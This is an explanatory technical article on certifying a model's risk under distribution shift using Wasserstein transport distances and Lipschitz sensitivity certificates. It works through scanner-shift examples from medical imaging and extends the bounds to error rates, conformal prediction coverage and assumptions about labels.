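# Bounding Risk under Distribution Shift with Lipschitz Constants and Sensitivity Certificates

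## What does it mean to bound risk under distribution shift?

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data developers test a model on and the data people later use it on. A good test score predicts later performance only to the extent that the new data resemble the old, and for most models nobody can say in advance how much a given shift will increase the loss. A family of mathematical results gives a partial answer. If the model's loss cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes, the average loss can rise by at most that rate times the distance between the old data and the new. The mathematics is old and short, but the rate and the distance are difficult to determine.

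In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on medical scans from one manufacturer's machines, then tested them on scans from that manufacturer and from others. They measured AUC, which is how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). A network trained to find prostate tumours in Siemens MRI images scored 0.791 on Siemens images but 0.505, almost chance, on images from other machines. A network trained to stage breast tumours, also on Siemens MRI, scored 0.791 on Siemens images and 0.796 on GE images. Because both networks scored the same on Siemens images, those scores could not be used to predict which one would fail on other machines.

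Different scanners usually serve different patients, so part of such a loss may come from differences between the patients. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, ruled this out by scanning the same stained tumour slides on three scanners, which changed the images but not the diagnoses. They trained one classifier per scanner and tested all of them on images from a single scanner. Four of their seven models were noticeably less accurate when the training images came from another scanner, while two stayed about as accurate.

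### Predictor, loss and risk

The predictor f is the trained model, a function from inputs to outputs. Here the input x is an image, and f(x) might be the probability of a tumour. A loss function ℓ penalises the difference between this output and the true label y. The composed loss, g(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y), includes the predictor, so it depends only on the data point. The risk is the average composed loss over a distribution of data points. We write R_P for the risk on the source distribution P (the old scanner's images with their labels) and R_Q for the risk on the shifted distribution Q. Developers can estimate R_P from a test set, but the hospital with the new scanner wants to know R_Q.

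AUC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging a penalty over individual patients, so it is not a risk in this sense. The figures above illustrate the problem, but the bound below does not apply to them directly.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of the label given the input unchanged. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners among its common causes in medicine. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes acquisition shift (a change in scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol) from population shift, where the patients differ, and prevalence shift, where the disease is more or less common. In practice, these shifts occur together. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested classifiers of white blood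 cells on four image collections that differ in scanner, site and stain. On the collection that supplied the training images, the classifiers reached a macro-F1 (a score averaged over the cell types, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.98. On the other collections, the score fell by 34 to 72 per cent. Because scanner, site and stain all changed together, it is unknown how much of the drop the scanners caused.

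### Moving one distribution onto another

Bounding risk requires a measure of how far Q is from P, and this measure is built from a ground metric, which is a distance between individual data points. For simplicity, we can represent each image by its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and use the difference in brightness as the ground metric. In this example, half of the old scanner's images have brightness 0.2 and half have 0.6, while half of the new scanner's images have brightness 0.3 and half have 0.7.

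A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs points of P with points of Q, in effect a plan for moving P onto Q. One plan moves 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7, an average distance of 0.1. Another moves 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3, an average of (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. A plan may also split the mass at a point. If each old point sends half of its images to each new point, the average is 0.25. The transport distance W1, or Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it to the least effort needed to turn one pile of dirt into another. In the example, W1 is 0.1. No plan has a smaller average, because the mean brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and images that move by less than 0.1 on average cannot raise their mean by 0.1.

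Scanning the same tissue on two machines can provide a coupling between their images. PLISM, the public dataset used in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), contains tissue sections that seven scanners digitised, and the company Owkin has aligned the images so that each of 16,278 locations has a matching tile from every scanner. Since W1 is the minimum average distance over all couplings, the average distance between matching tiles from two scanners is an upper bound on W1 between their sets of tiles.

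W1 is an average, so it can be small even when some images change a lot. If one image in five goes from brightness 0.2 to 0.7 and the rest stay the same, W1 is again 0.1.

### How fast the loss can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Kuhn and colleagues picture it as the slope of the steepest line segment joining two points on the function's graph. For the composed loss, each fixed label gives a function of the image alone, and the constant is the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions.

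Suppose that every image in the brightness example shows a tumour, that the predictor returns a tumour probability, and that the penalty is one minus this probability. Suppose also that the predictor returns 1 for any image up to brightness 0.55, and that its output then falls by 0.02 for each further 0.01 of brightness. The composed loss is 0 up to brightness 0.55, then rises with a slope of 2 to reach 0.9 at full brightness. Its global Lipschitz constant is 2. A local Lipschitz constant counts only pairs in a stated region, and between brightness 0 and 0.5 it is 0. This local constant is correct, but it doesn't help a hospital whose new images have brightness 0.7, because they fall outside that region.

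The Lipschitz constant also depends on the ground metric. Suppose every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image is brightened by 0.01. The image moves by 0.01 if distance is the largest change in any one pixel, but by 0.01 × 224 = 2.24 under the Euclidean metric (the square root of the summed squared changes). If the loss differs by 0.1 between the two images, the ratio of loss change to distance is 10 in the first metric and about 0.045 in the second. No single factor converts one metric into the other, since a change of 0.5 in a single pixel has length 0.5 in both. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its metric therefore means very little, and the constant must use the same metric as any transport distance it is multiplied by.

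The bound depends on the loss as well as the predictor. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) bounds how fast the composed loss can change by the product of the Lipschitz constants of the predictor and the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, contributes a factor of 1/a when outputs are confined between a and 1 − a, which is 100 when a = 0.01. The error rate has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its penalty jumps from 0 to 1 where the predicted class changes, so the theory requires a smoother loss in its place.

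### The shift-risk bound

Two more terms complete the set. A sensitivity certificate L is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the composed loss, and a transport radius ρ is an upper limit on the transport distance between P and Q. The shift-risk bound is then

R_Q ≤ R_P + L·ρ,

and it holds for every Q within the radius, provided that the labels do not themselves change abruptly between nearby images. Kuhn and colleagues derive an inequality of this form in a few lines, for the case where P is an estimate of an unknown true distribution. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, apply it to a predictor that moves from training data to different test data.

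In the brightness example, the loss is 0 at brightness 0.2 and 0.1 at brightness 0.6, so R_P = 0.05. With L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25. The true risk on the new scanner is only 0.15, the average of a loss of 0 at brightness 0.3 and 0.3 at brightness 0.7. But another machine could leave the dark images at 0.2 and move the bright ones from 0.6 to 0.8. Its transport distance is also 0.1, and its risk is exactly 0.25. Because the same bound must hold for both machines, it looks pessimistic for the new scanner.

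Most losses in this literature have a known maximum M. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) includes such a maximum, along with a Lipschitz constant, among the standard regularity conditions. Since no distribution whatever can push the risk above M, a bound that reaches M is vacuous. Setting R_P + L·ρ equal to M and solving for the radius gives the threshold:

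ρ = (M − R_P)/L.

At this radius and beyond, the bound carries no information. With M = 1, the radius in the example is 0.95/2 = 0.475, nearly half of the brightness scale. If the certificate were 1,000 instead of 2, the radius would be 0.00095, and a shift too faint for anyone to see would make the bound uninformative. The bound stops being useful even sooner, because a predictor that answers 0.5 to every image has a loss of 0.5 on each. Once the bound passes 0.5 (at a radius of 0.225 when L = 2), it gives no reason to prefer the trained model to that constant predictor.

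### Measurement, estimate and certificate

Three quite different claims go under the name of robustness, and the brightness example can keep them apart.

A hospital might collect labelled images from the new scanner and find that the risk has risen from 0.05 to 0.15. This measured drop in performance is better information about that scanner than any bound, and a hospital that can get such labels should get them. But the result may not hold for another scanner at the same distance. The machine that pushes bright images to 0.8 is one example, and it doubles the rise in risk. Sharma and Tapadiva report a real case in which performance varied across shifted data. A classifier built on DinoBloom-L, a model for blood-cell images, scored 0.997 on its source data and 0.648, 0.552 and 0.385 on three shifted collections. Among the 15 models they compared, it ranked first on the first shifted collection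 and tenth on the second.

Alternatively, the developers might estimate the sensitivity from samples, by computing the ratio of loss change to input change for many pairs of images and keeping the largest. Suppose that they have only the old scanner's images. The loss differs by 0.1 between brightness 0.2 and brightness 0.6, so the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. With 0.25 in place of L, the "bound" is 0.075, which is half of the true risk on the new scanner, so the inequality is false. More images from the old scanner would not change the estimate, since all of them have brightness 0.2 or 0.6. Images at other brightnesses could raise it to at most 2, but the developers could not tell from the ratios alone how much higher it could go. A deliberate search for harmful inputs has the same defect. Gokavarapu and colleagues call it invalid to infer that a model is robust from a failed attack, since one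 failed search does not show that every input is safe.

A sensitivity certificate instead errs by being too high. It rests on a proof about every pair of inputs, and the method that produces it is sound if the stated upper bound is never below the true value. A sound method that returned 3 instead of 2 would give a shift-risk bound of 0.35, which is looser but still holds for every distribution within the radius, including those no one has sampled. The focus on the worst distribution in a set comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order.

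### What has to be justified

R_P is the easiest of the three numbers on the right-hand side to estimate. Developers have only a finite test set to estimate it from, but with 5,000 independent labelled images and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error below 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence. The radius and the sensitivity are harder to estimate, and each needs its own argument.

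Gokavarapu and colleagues let someone either prescribe the radius ρ as a design requirement or derive it from data as an upper limit with a stated confidence. A prescribed radius makes the guarantee conditional, because it covers any scanner within ρ but doesn't establish whether the hospital's scanner is one of them. If a hospital assumes a radius of 0.1 and the new scanner turns brightness 0.6 into 1.0, the transport distance is 0.2 and the risk is 0.45, well above the bound of 0.25, even though the certificate L = 2 was correct.

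For sensitivity, the same authors require only that the constant be sound. However, the proof must cover the whole region where the new images may fall. A certificate of 0 for images up to brightness 0.5 would have been sound in that range, but anyone who applied it to the new scanner would have concluded that the risk could not rise.

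## Why does transport distance times a Lipschitz constant bound the change in risk?

The shift-risk bound comes from pairing old data points with new ones. Within a pair, the loss can differ by at most its Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two points. Averaging over all the pairs therefore bounds the change in risk by the Lipschitz constant times the average distance. For now, assume that paired points share a label, so a tumour image from the old scanner is paired only with tumour images from the new one.

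### The proof from a coupling

Take any coupling π of P and Q that keeps labels in this way. It consists of pairs, each with a point (x, y) from P and a point (x′, y) from Q. Write E_π for the average over these pairs. Since the old points in the pairs follow P and the new points follow Q,

R_Q − R_P = E_π[g(x′, y) − g(x, y)].

This is an exact equation, and it holds for every such coupling, however wasteful, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. For a single pair, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

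g(x′, y) − g(x, y) ≤ L·d(x, x′),

where d is the ground metric. Averaging this over the pairs gives

R_Q − R_P ≤ L·E_π[d(x, x′)].

The left-hand side is the same for every coupling, so we may choose the coupling with the smallest average distance. That average is W1, which is at most ρ, so R_Q ≤ R_P + L·ρ.

In the brightness example, the choice of coupling changes the bound but not the average rise in loss. The old images have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, the new ones 0.3 and 0.7, and L = 2. If the coupling moves 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7, the loss stays at 0 for the dark images and rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for the bright ones, so the average rise is 0.1. If it moves 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3, the loss changes by +0.3 and −0.1, and the average rise is still 0.1. The bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the short moves and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the long ones. Even the smaller bound is twice the true rise, because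 it allows the loss on the dark images to rise by 0.2 when that loss does not change.

Because the inequality holds for every coupling, we don't need to find the one with the smallest average distance. When the same tissue is scanned on two machines, the two scans have the same label, so L times the average distance between paired scans bounds the increase in risk, though possibly less tightly than L·W1.

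The proof also works with P and Q exchanged, so the risk can fall by at most L·W1 too. Kuhn and colleagues state the result in this two-sided form. Lee and Raginsky (2018) draw a further consequence in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*. If a hospital has measured the risk on one shifted distribution Q within radius ρ of P, the risk on any other distribution within that radius can be at most 2·L·ρ higher, because the two distributions are at most 2ρ apart.

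### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

The coupling proof establishes that L·W1 is enough, but not that a smaller number would fail. For that we need a theorem that Kantorovich and Rubinstein published in 1958:

W1(P, Q) = the largest value of E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] over all functions φ with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The coupling proof with L = 1 already shows half of this theorem, that a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions differ by at most W1. The theorem's main content is the other half, that some 1-Lipschitz functions make this difference equal to W1 or as close to it as we like.

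In the brightness example, φ can be brightness itself, whose mean rises by 0.1, which equals W1. The choice of φ depends on the shift. If a scanner darkened the images at 0.2 to 0.1 and brightened those at 0.6 to 0.7, the mean brightness would not change, although W1 would still be 0.1. For this shift, φ can be the distance from mid-brightness, φ(x) = |x − 0.4|, whose mean rises by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3.

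Kuhn and colleagues explain the duality with a haulage contractor. The owner of a pile of dirt wants it moved, and a contractor offers to buy the dirt where it lies and sell it back where the owner wants it. The owner accepts only if the difference between the two prices never exceeds the cost of hauling the dirt there. Under that condition, the contractor's largest profit equals the owner's smallest hauling cost. When the cost is the distance, the contractor can use one price list φ for both buying and selling, and the owner's condition requires φ to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

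The theorem gives a second proof of the shift-risk bound, the one Kuhn and colleagues use. Dividing the composed loss by L gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so its average changes by at most W1. Multiplying by L again gives the bound. The theorem also shows that L·W1 is the smallest bound possible if only L and W1 are known. For any P and Q, multiplying the best φ by L produces a function with Lipschitz constant L whose average rises by L·W1, so no smaller limit is correct for every function with that constant. But this worst function may look nothing like the model's loss, and whether a particular loss reaches the limit at every radius is a separate question.

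A specific loss can reach the bound for a specific shift. In an example from *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, all the source data sit at z = 1, and the trained model's loss is |1 − z|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The source risk is 0, and the risk on any other distribution is the average distance from 1. This average equals W1 because the only possible transport plan moves all the mass from z = 1.

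The theorem also applies to shifts other than changes of scanner or site. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, use it for algorithms that choose their own training data, for example by adding images that the current model has labelled. They bound the distance between the population and the initial random sample, bound how far the algorithm can distort that sample, and add the two bounds. Duality converts the total into a limit on how far the final training risk can understate the population risk. Rodemann and Bailie point out that if the algorithm happens to move the sample back towards the population, the two distances partly cancel, but the bound still adds them in full.

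### Lipschitz constants of common losses

The composed loss g(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y) is a chain of two functions, and developers usually bound its rate of change one link at a time. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the predictor and L_ℓ that of the loss as a function of the predictor's output, with the label fixed. Then

|g(x′, y) − g(x, y)| ≤ L_ℓ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_ℓ·L_f·d(x, x′),

so L_ℓ·L_f is a sensitivity certificate if both factors are proven upper bounds. The norm ‖·‖ on the outputs must be the same in both factors.

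In two-class classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and the predictor returns a real score u that is positive when it favours +1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yu), falls at rate 1 as yu increases to 1 and is zero from there on, so L_ℓ = 1. With the label fixed, the composed loss therefore changes no faster than the score. Lee and Raginsky use the hinge loss to illustrate their bound for Lipschitz losses.

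The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yu)). The size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^(yu)), which is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the score becomes badly wrong. No smaller constant works for all scores, so L_ℓ = 1 again.

With more than two classes, the predictor usually returns a vector of scores z, called logits, with one entry per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k = e^(z_k)/Σ_j e^(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. As a function of the logits, this is

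ℓ(z, y) = −z_y + log Σ_k e^(z_k).

Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and p_k with respect to any other logit. The squared Euclidean length of the gradient is therefore

(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k² ≤ 2(1 − p_y)² ≤ 2.

The first inequality holds because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed the square of their sum. So L_ℓ = √2, about 1.41. The slope of the loss approaches √2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong class. If we measured the distance between logit vectors by the largest change in any one logit, the constant would be 2. Where the model gives the true class a probability of at least 0.9, the slope is at most √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14, but a global constant does not reflect this smaller bound.

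Regression is less convenient. The squared error (u − y)² has slope 2(u − y), which grows without limit as the prediction moves away from the target, so no finite constant covers all predictions. To get one, we have to confine both quantities. If outputs lie between −A and A and targets between −B and B, then

|(u′ − y)² − (u − y)²| = |u′ − u|·|u′ + u − 2y| ≤ 2(A + B)·|u′ − u|,

and L_ℓ = 2(A + B). Absolute error, |u − y|, has a constant of 1 with no such restriction. The Huber loss is a compromise that equals half the squared error for errors up to a threshold δ and continues as a straight line beyond it, which gives it a constant of δ.

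Lee and Raginsky also bound the squared-error risk of predictors that may have no finite Lipschitz constant because their slope can grow with the size of the input. They replace the steepest slope with a root-mean-square slope. For each pair, the change in loss is at most a slope times a distance, and the average of this product is at most the root-mean-square slope times the root-mean-square distance. The smallest root-mean-square distance over all couplings is the Wasserstein-2 distance. It is never smaller than W1 and gives extra weight to long moves, so the radius has to be larger. Outputs and targets must still be bounded.

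### When the product is larger than it needs to be

The product L_ℓ·L_f is at least the Lipschitz constant of the composed loss. It can be much larger because it multiplies the steepest slope of the loss by the steepest slope of the predictor, even if the two never occur at the same input.

With cross-entropy, multiplying separate Lipschitz constants can make the bound much larger than necessary. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, and its slope is 1/p in absolute value. If outputs stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the largest slope is 100, which is the factor of 1/a that Chen and Xia's analysis requires. Suppose the model computes p by applying the logistic function to a single score. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the product of the two constants is 100 × 1/4 = 25. But the slope of the loss as a function of the score is (1/p)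 × p(1 − p) = 1 − p in absolute value, which is at most 0.99. The product is too large because the two maximum slopes occur at different probabilities, 100 at p = 0.01 and 1/4 at p = 0.5. Treating the logistic function as part of the loss gives a constant of 1 with respect to the score, which makes the certificate for this model 25 times smaller.

The product of Lipschitz constants can also be loose because it ignores the directions in which the outputs move. Suppose a predictor has two logits that both equal 10x. Its Lipschitz constant is 10√2 in the Euclidean norm, and multiplying by the softmax constant gives √2 × 10√2 = 20. But because the logits are always equal, the probabilities stay at one half each and the loss never changes, so the true constant of the composed loss is 0.

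The product is a much tighter bound when there is a single score and two classes. At every score, the hinge loss has slope 1 for at least one of the two labels. The constant of the composed loss is the largest over the labels, so it equals L_f and the product is exact. The logistic loss has a slope of at least 1/2 for one of the labels, so the product is at most twice the true constant. With either loss, any serious overestimate must come from the value the developers use for L_f.

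### Error rate

The bound does not apply directly to a classifier's error rate, which is what most users want to know, because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The usual repair is to put a sloping loss on top of the jump. Define the margin m as the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and count an answer as wrong when m ≤ 0. The ramp loss with width γ is 1 for m ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at m = γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its slope is 1/γ. It is never below the error penalty, so its average is never below the error rate. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L_m as a function of the input, the shift-risk bound for the ramp loss gives

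error rate on Q ≤ (average ramp loss on P) + L_m·ρ/γ.

When the predictor's logits have Lipschitz constant L_f in the Euclidean norm, L_m is at most √2·L_f, because moving a vector by a Euclidean distance d changes the difference between any two of its entries by at most √2·d.

The average ramp loss on P is at most the share of source images with a margin below γ, which developers can measure on a labelled test set. A shift must move an image by at least γ/L_m to turn a correct answer with margin γ into an error. If images move by ρ on average, the share that can move that far is at most L_m·ρ/γ, the other term in the bound.

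A small γ makes the ramp narrow and the loss steep, which increases the transport term, while a large γ penalizes more correct predictions for having small margins. Suppose that L_m = 2 and ρ = 0.01, that 3 per cent of the source images are misclassified, and that each successive margin interval of width 0.1, starting at zero, contains another 4 per cent of all images. With γ = 0.05, 5 per cent of the images have a margin below γ and the transport term is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the bound on the error rate is 45 per cent. With γ = 0.5, the transport term falls to 0.04 but the share of images below γ rises to 23 per cent, which gives a bound of 27 per cent. With γ = 0.2, the bound is 11 + 10 = 21 per cent.

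Developers can do better by using the average ramp loss itself, which charges a narrow escape almost the full penalty and an image with a margin just under γ almost nothing. In the example it equals 0.03 + 0.2γ, and the best width, about 0.32, brings the bound down to just under 16 per cent. If they pick γ by looking at the same test set from which they estimate the source term, their allowance for sampling error has to cover every width they tried. (Averaging predictions over random noise added to the input is another way to get rid of the jump.)

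### Coverage of prediction sets

A similar jump occurs in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Coverage is the rate at which these sets contain the true label, and developers choose a target for it, such as 90 per cent. They compute a score s(x, y) for each of n labelled calibration points, such as the absolute error |f(x) − y|, where a larger score means a worse fit. For a target coverage of 1 − α, they set the threshold τ to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. With 999 calibration points and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most τ. If the new points come from the same distribution as the calibration points, the coverage in this example is at least 0.9, and at most 0.901 if no two scores are equal.

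The true label lies in the set exactly when its score is at most τ. Coverage is therefore F(τ), where the distribution function F(t) is the share of points with a score of at most t. When the data shift from P to Q, coverage changes from F_P(τ) to F_Q(τ). To bound this change, we need to know how much a distribution function can change at a single threshold when the scores move by a small average distance.

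It can change a great deal if many scores lie just below the threshold, so we need a limit on how crowded they are. Suppose that the scores have a density of at most C under P, which means that no interval of width w contains more than a share C·w of them. Let W1 now stand for the transport distance between the two distributions of scores, and take a ramp h that is 1 for scores up to τ − ε and falls in a straight line to 0 at τ. Three inequalities give the result:

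- F_Q(τ) ≥ E_Q[h], because h is never above 1 and is 0 beyond τ.
- E_Q[h] ≥ E_P[h] − W1/ε, because h has Lipschitz constant 1/ε.
- E_P[h] ≥ F_P(τ) − C·ε/2, because h differs from 1 only across a width of ε, by one half on average, and the density there is at most C.

Together they give

F_P(τ) − F_Q(τ) ≤ W1/ε + C·ε/2.

The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at ε = √(2·W1/C), where its value is √(2·C·W1). A ramp on the other side of τ gives the same bound on a rise in coverage.

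Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves this inequality for every threshold at once. He studies how closely one probability distribution approximates another, and uses the inequality to turn a bound on W1 into a bound on the Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between two distribution functions. Only one of the two distributions needs a density, so the scores under Q can have any distribution.

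With C = 2 and W1 = 0.01, the best width is ε = √(0.02/2) = 0.1. Each term is then 0.1, so coverage can change by at most 0.2. Sets built for 90 per cent coverage could contain the true label only 70 per cent of the time.

This can happen. If the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their density is 2 and the threshold for 90 per cent coverage is 0.45. Moving every score between 0.35 and 0.45 to just past 0.45 shifts 20 per cent of the points by an average of 0.05, so W1 is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and coverage falls to 70 per cent. The formula therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions.

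More ordinary shifts reduce coverage far less. If every score rises by 0.01, W1 is again 0.01, but coverage drops only from 90 to 88 per cent, a tenth of the drop the bound allows. Gaunt and Li (2022) note in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* that the inequality typically gives too slow a rate. For averages of n independent variables, for example, the true Kolmogorov distance to the normal distribution shrinks like 1/√n, but the square root of the Wasserstein bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

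Because of the square root, the limit shrinks more slowly than the distance. Reducing W1 by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, reduces the limit only by a factor of 10, from 0.2 to 0.02. For a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, the limit on the change in risk shrinks in proportion to the distance. The slower rate here is due to the jump. The error rate also has a square-root bound, since it is the distribution function of the margin at 0. If the margin's density is at most C, the error rate can rise by at most √(2·C·L_m·ρ). With C = 0.4, this gives the bound of just under 16 per cent in the example above.

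The bound weakens or fails when many scores are concentrated at or near one value. A density that grows like 1/√|t − t₀| near some score t₀ has no maximum, but short intervals still hold only a small share of the points. Gaunt and Li extend the inequality to such cases, where the bound shrinks only as the cube root of W1. If a fixed share of the points has exactly the same score, this bound fails too. For example, if 30 per cent of the calibration scores equal τ, an arbitrarily small increase in those scores lowers coverage by 30 percentage points.

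Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, connect the inequality to the inputs. If the score has Lipschitz constant κ as a function of the input, then any coupling of the inputs is also a coupling of the scores, and each pair of scores is at most κ times as far apart as the pair of inputs. The transport distance between the scores is therefore at most κ times that between the inputs, and

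loss of coverage ≤ √(2·C·κ·ρ).

For the absolute error with fixed labels, κ is at most L_f. With L_f = 2 and C = 2, an input shift of 0.005 is enough to produce the limit of 0.2. Xu and colleagues treat the typical label as a function of the input, so their κ also depends on how fast that function changes with the input. They add a term for shifts that change the function itself.

Unlike the distance between the inputs, κ depends on the model, so training can reduce it. Reducing κ tightens the bound only if C does not rise enough to offset the reduction. For example, dividing every score by 10 also divides κ by 10, but it makes the scores ten times as dense, which raises C and leaves the bound unchanged.

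An alternative is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of values. Applied to the scores, it bounds the loss of coverage without any assumption about density. When every score in the even spread rises by 0.01, it equals 0.02, the true loss of coverage, while the transport bound is 0.2. Xu and colleagues reject it because it ignores where the score distributions differ, whereas coverage depends on what happens at one threshold. It is also a poor fit for anyone who starts from unlabelled images. If one can always tell from an image which scanner produced it, the total variation distance between the two scanners' images is 1, its maximum, however faint the differences are, while the transport distance can still be small.

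## What must be assumed about the labels?

The proof of the shift-risk bound assumed that paired images share a label, which is safe when the same tissue has passed through two scanners. But when P and Q are just two collections of images, a small change can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Suppose a 224 by 224 greyscale image contains a 5 by 5 pixel lesion that is 0.4 brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing the lesion changes 25 pixels by 0.4 each, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of √25 × 0.4 = 2. Brightening the whole image by 0.01, which nobody would notice, moves it farther, by 224 × 0.01 = 2.24.

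The predictor's Lipschitz constant limits how much f(x) can change when the lesion disappears, but not how much the correct answer changes. A predictor that gives both images the same output has a Lipschitz constant of 0 between them but is wrong about one. The bound therefore needs an assumption about the labels, and the assumptions in use rule out quite different shifts.

### Infinite cost for a changed label

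The simplest assumption goes into the ground metric. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, define the distance between two labelled points as

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

A plan that changes the labels of any positive share of the data has infinite average cost. If the transport distance is finite, the optimal plans therefore change labels with probability zero, and the coupling proof works unchanged. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, use the same infinite cost to extend their theorem on worst-case risk to classification "in the absence of label noise".

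The distance can be finite only if each class makes up the same share of P and Q. If 10 per cent of the old hospital's images show tumours and 10.1 per cent of the new hospital's do, every plan has to turn some healthy images into tumour images, so the distance is infinite. This rules out any change in prevalence. It also rules out a new guideline under which pathologists call more borderline cases malignant, even if no image changes.

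The assumption still allows changes of scanner, stain or lighting, as long as the cases stay the same. It fits the slides that Chai and colleagues scanned on three machines, and the changes of colour, hue and brightness that Kumar and colleagues apply to small photographs of animals and vehicles.

Kumar and colleagues call such a shift a covariate shift, although the term usually means that the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Suppose that healthy images have brightness 0.2 and tumour images 0.6, and that a new scanner adds 0.4 to both. Every image keeps its label and moves by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound applies. But brightness 0.6 used to indicate a tumour and now indicates healthy tissue, so the distribution of the label given the input has changed.

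### Finite cost for a changed label

Lee and Raginsky allow labels to change, but a label change adds to the distance between points. In their hinge loss example, the distance between two labelled points (x, y) and (x′, y′) is d(x, x′), plus 1 if the labels differ. Suppose the score f has Lipschitz constant L_f and never exceeds B in absolute value. If the labels agree, the loss changes by at most L_f·d(x, x′). If they differ, it can change by up to 2B more, because flipping the label can move yf(x) from B to −B. The loss, as a function of the labelled point, therefore has Lipschitz constant at most max{2B, L_f} under this distance.

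If the scores lie between −5 and 5 and L_f = 2, this constant is 10. A plan that changes 5 per cent of the labels and moves the images by 0.1 on average has a cost of 0.15, so the risk can rise by at most 1.5. Much of this bound comes from arbitrarily setting the cost of a changed label to 1. If that cost is set to 5, the constant falls to max{10/5, 2} = 2, the cost of the plan rises to 0.1 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the bound falls to 0.7.

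If the distance between different labels is finite, the bound can cover prevalence shift and relabelling, but only in small amounts. With a label distance of 1 and a radius of 0.01, the bound covers no distribution whose share of tumours differs from the old one by more than one percentage point. If prevalence rises because more patients are ill, the transport plan also has to move healthy images to where the tumour images are, which increases the distance between the two distributions.

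### Comparing only the inputs

A hospital needs labelled images from the new scanner to compute either of these distances. Unlabelled images are much cheaper, but they only allow the hospital to measure the transport distance between the inputs.

Lee and Raginsky give a condition under which the distance between the labelled distributions equals the distance between the inputs. Under this condition, the shift sends each input x to T(x), and the label distribution at T(x) under Q is the one at x under P. T must also be invertible and an optimal way of moving the old inputs onto the new ones. The scanner that adds 0.4 to every image meets this condition, since no way of moving the inputs has a smaller average distance. A scanner that reverses the contrast, so that healthy images go from 0.2 to 0.6 and tumour images from 0.6 to 0.2, does not meet it. The old and new inputs then have the same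 distribution, so the distance between them is 0, but the labelled distributions are 0.4 apart.

Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift instead. With ρ as an upper limit on the distance between the input distributions, they state that

R_Q ≤ R_P + ρ·L_ℓ·L_f.

In the proof, they pair x with x′, draw a label y from the label distribution at x, and compare ℓ(f(x), y) with ℓ(f(x′), y). But under covariate shift, the label of x′ has to come from the label distribution at x′. What they bound is the risk on a distribution whose inputs follow Q and whose labels have travelled over from P. In general, that distribution is not Q. (The preprint dates from 6 February 2026, and its record later that month listed no revision.)

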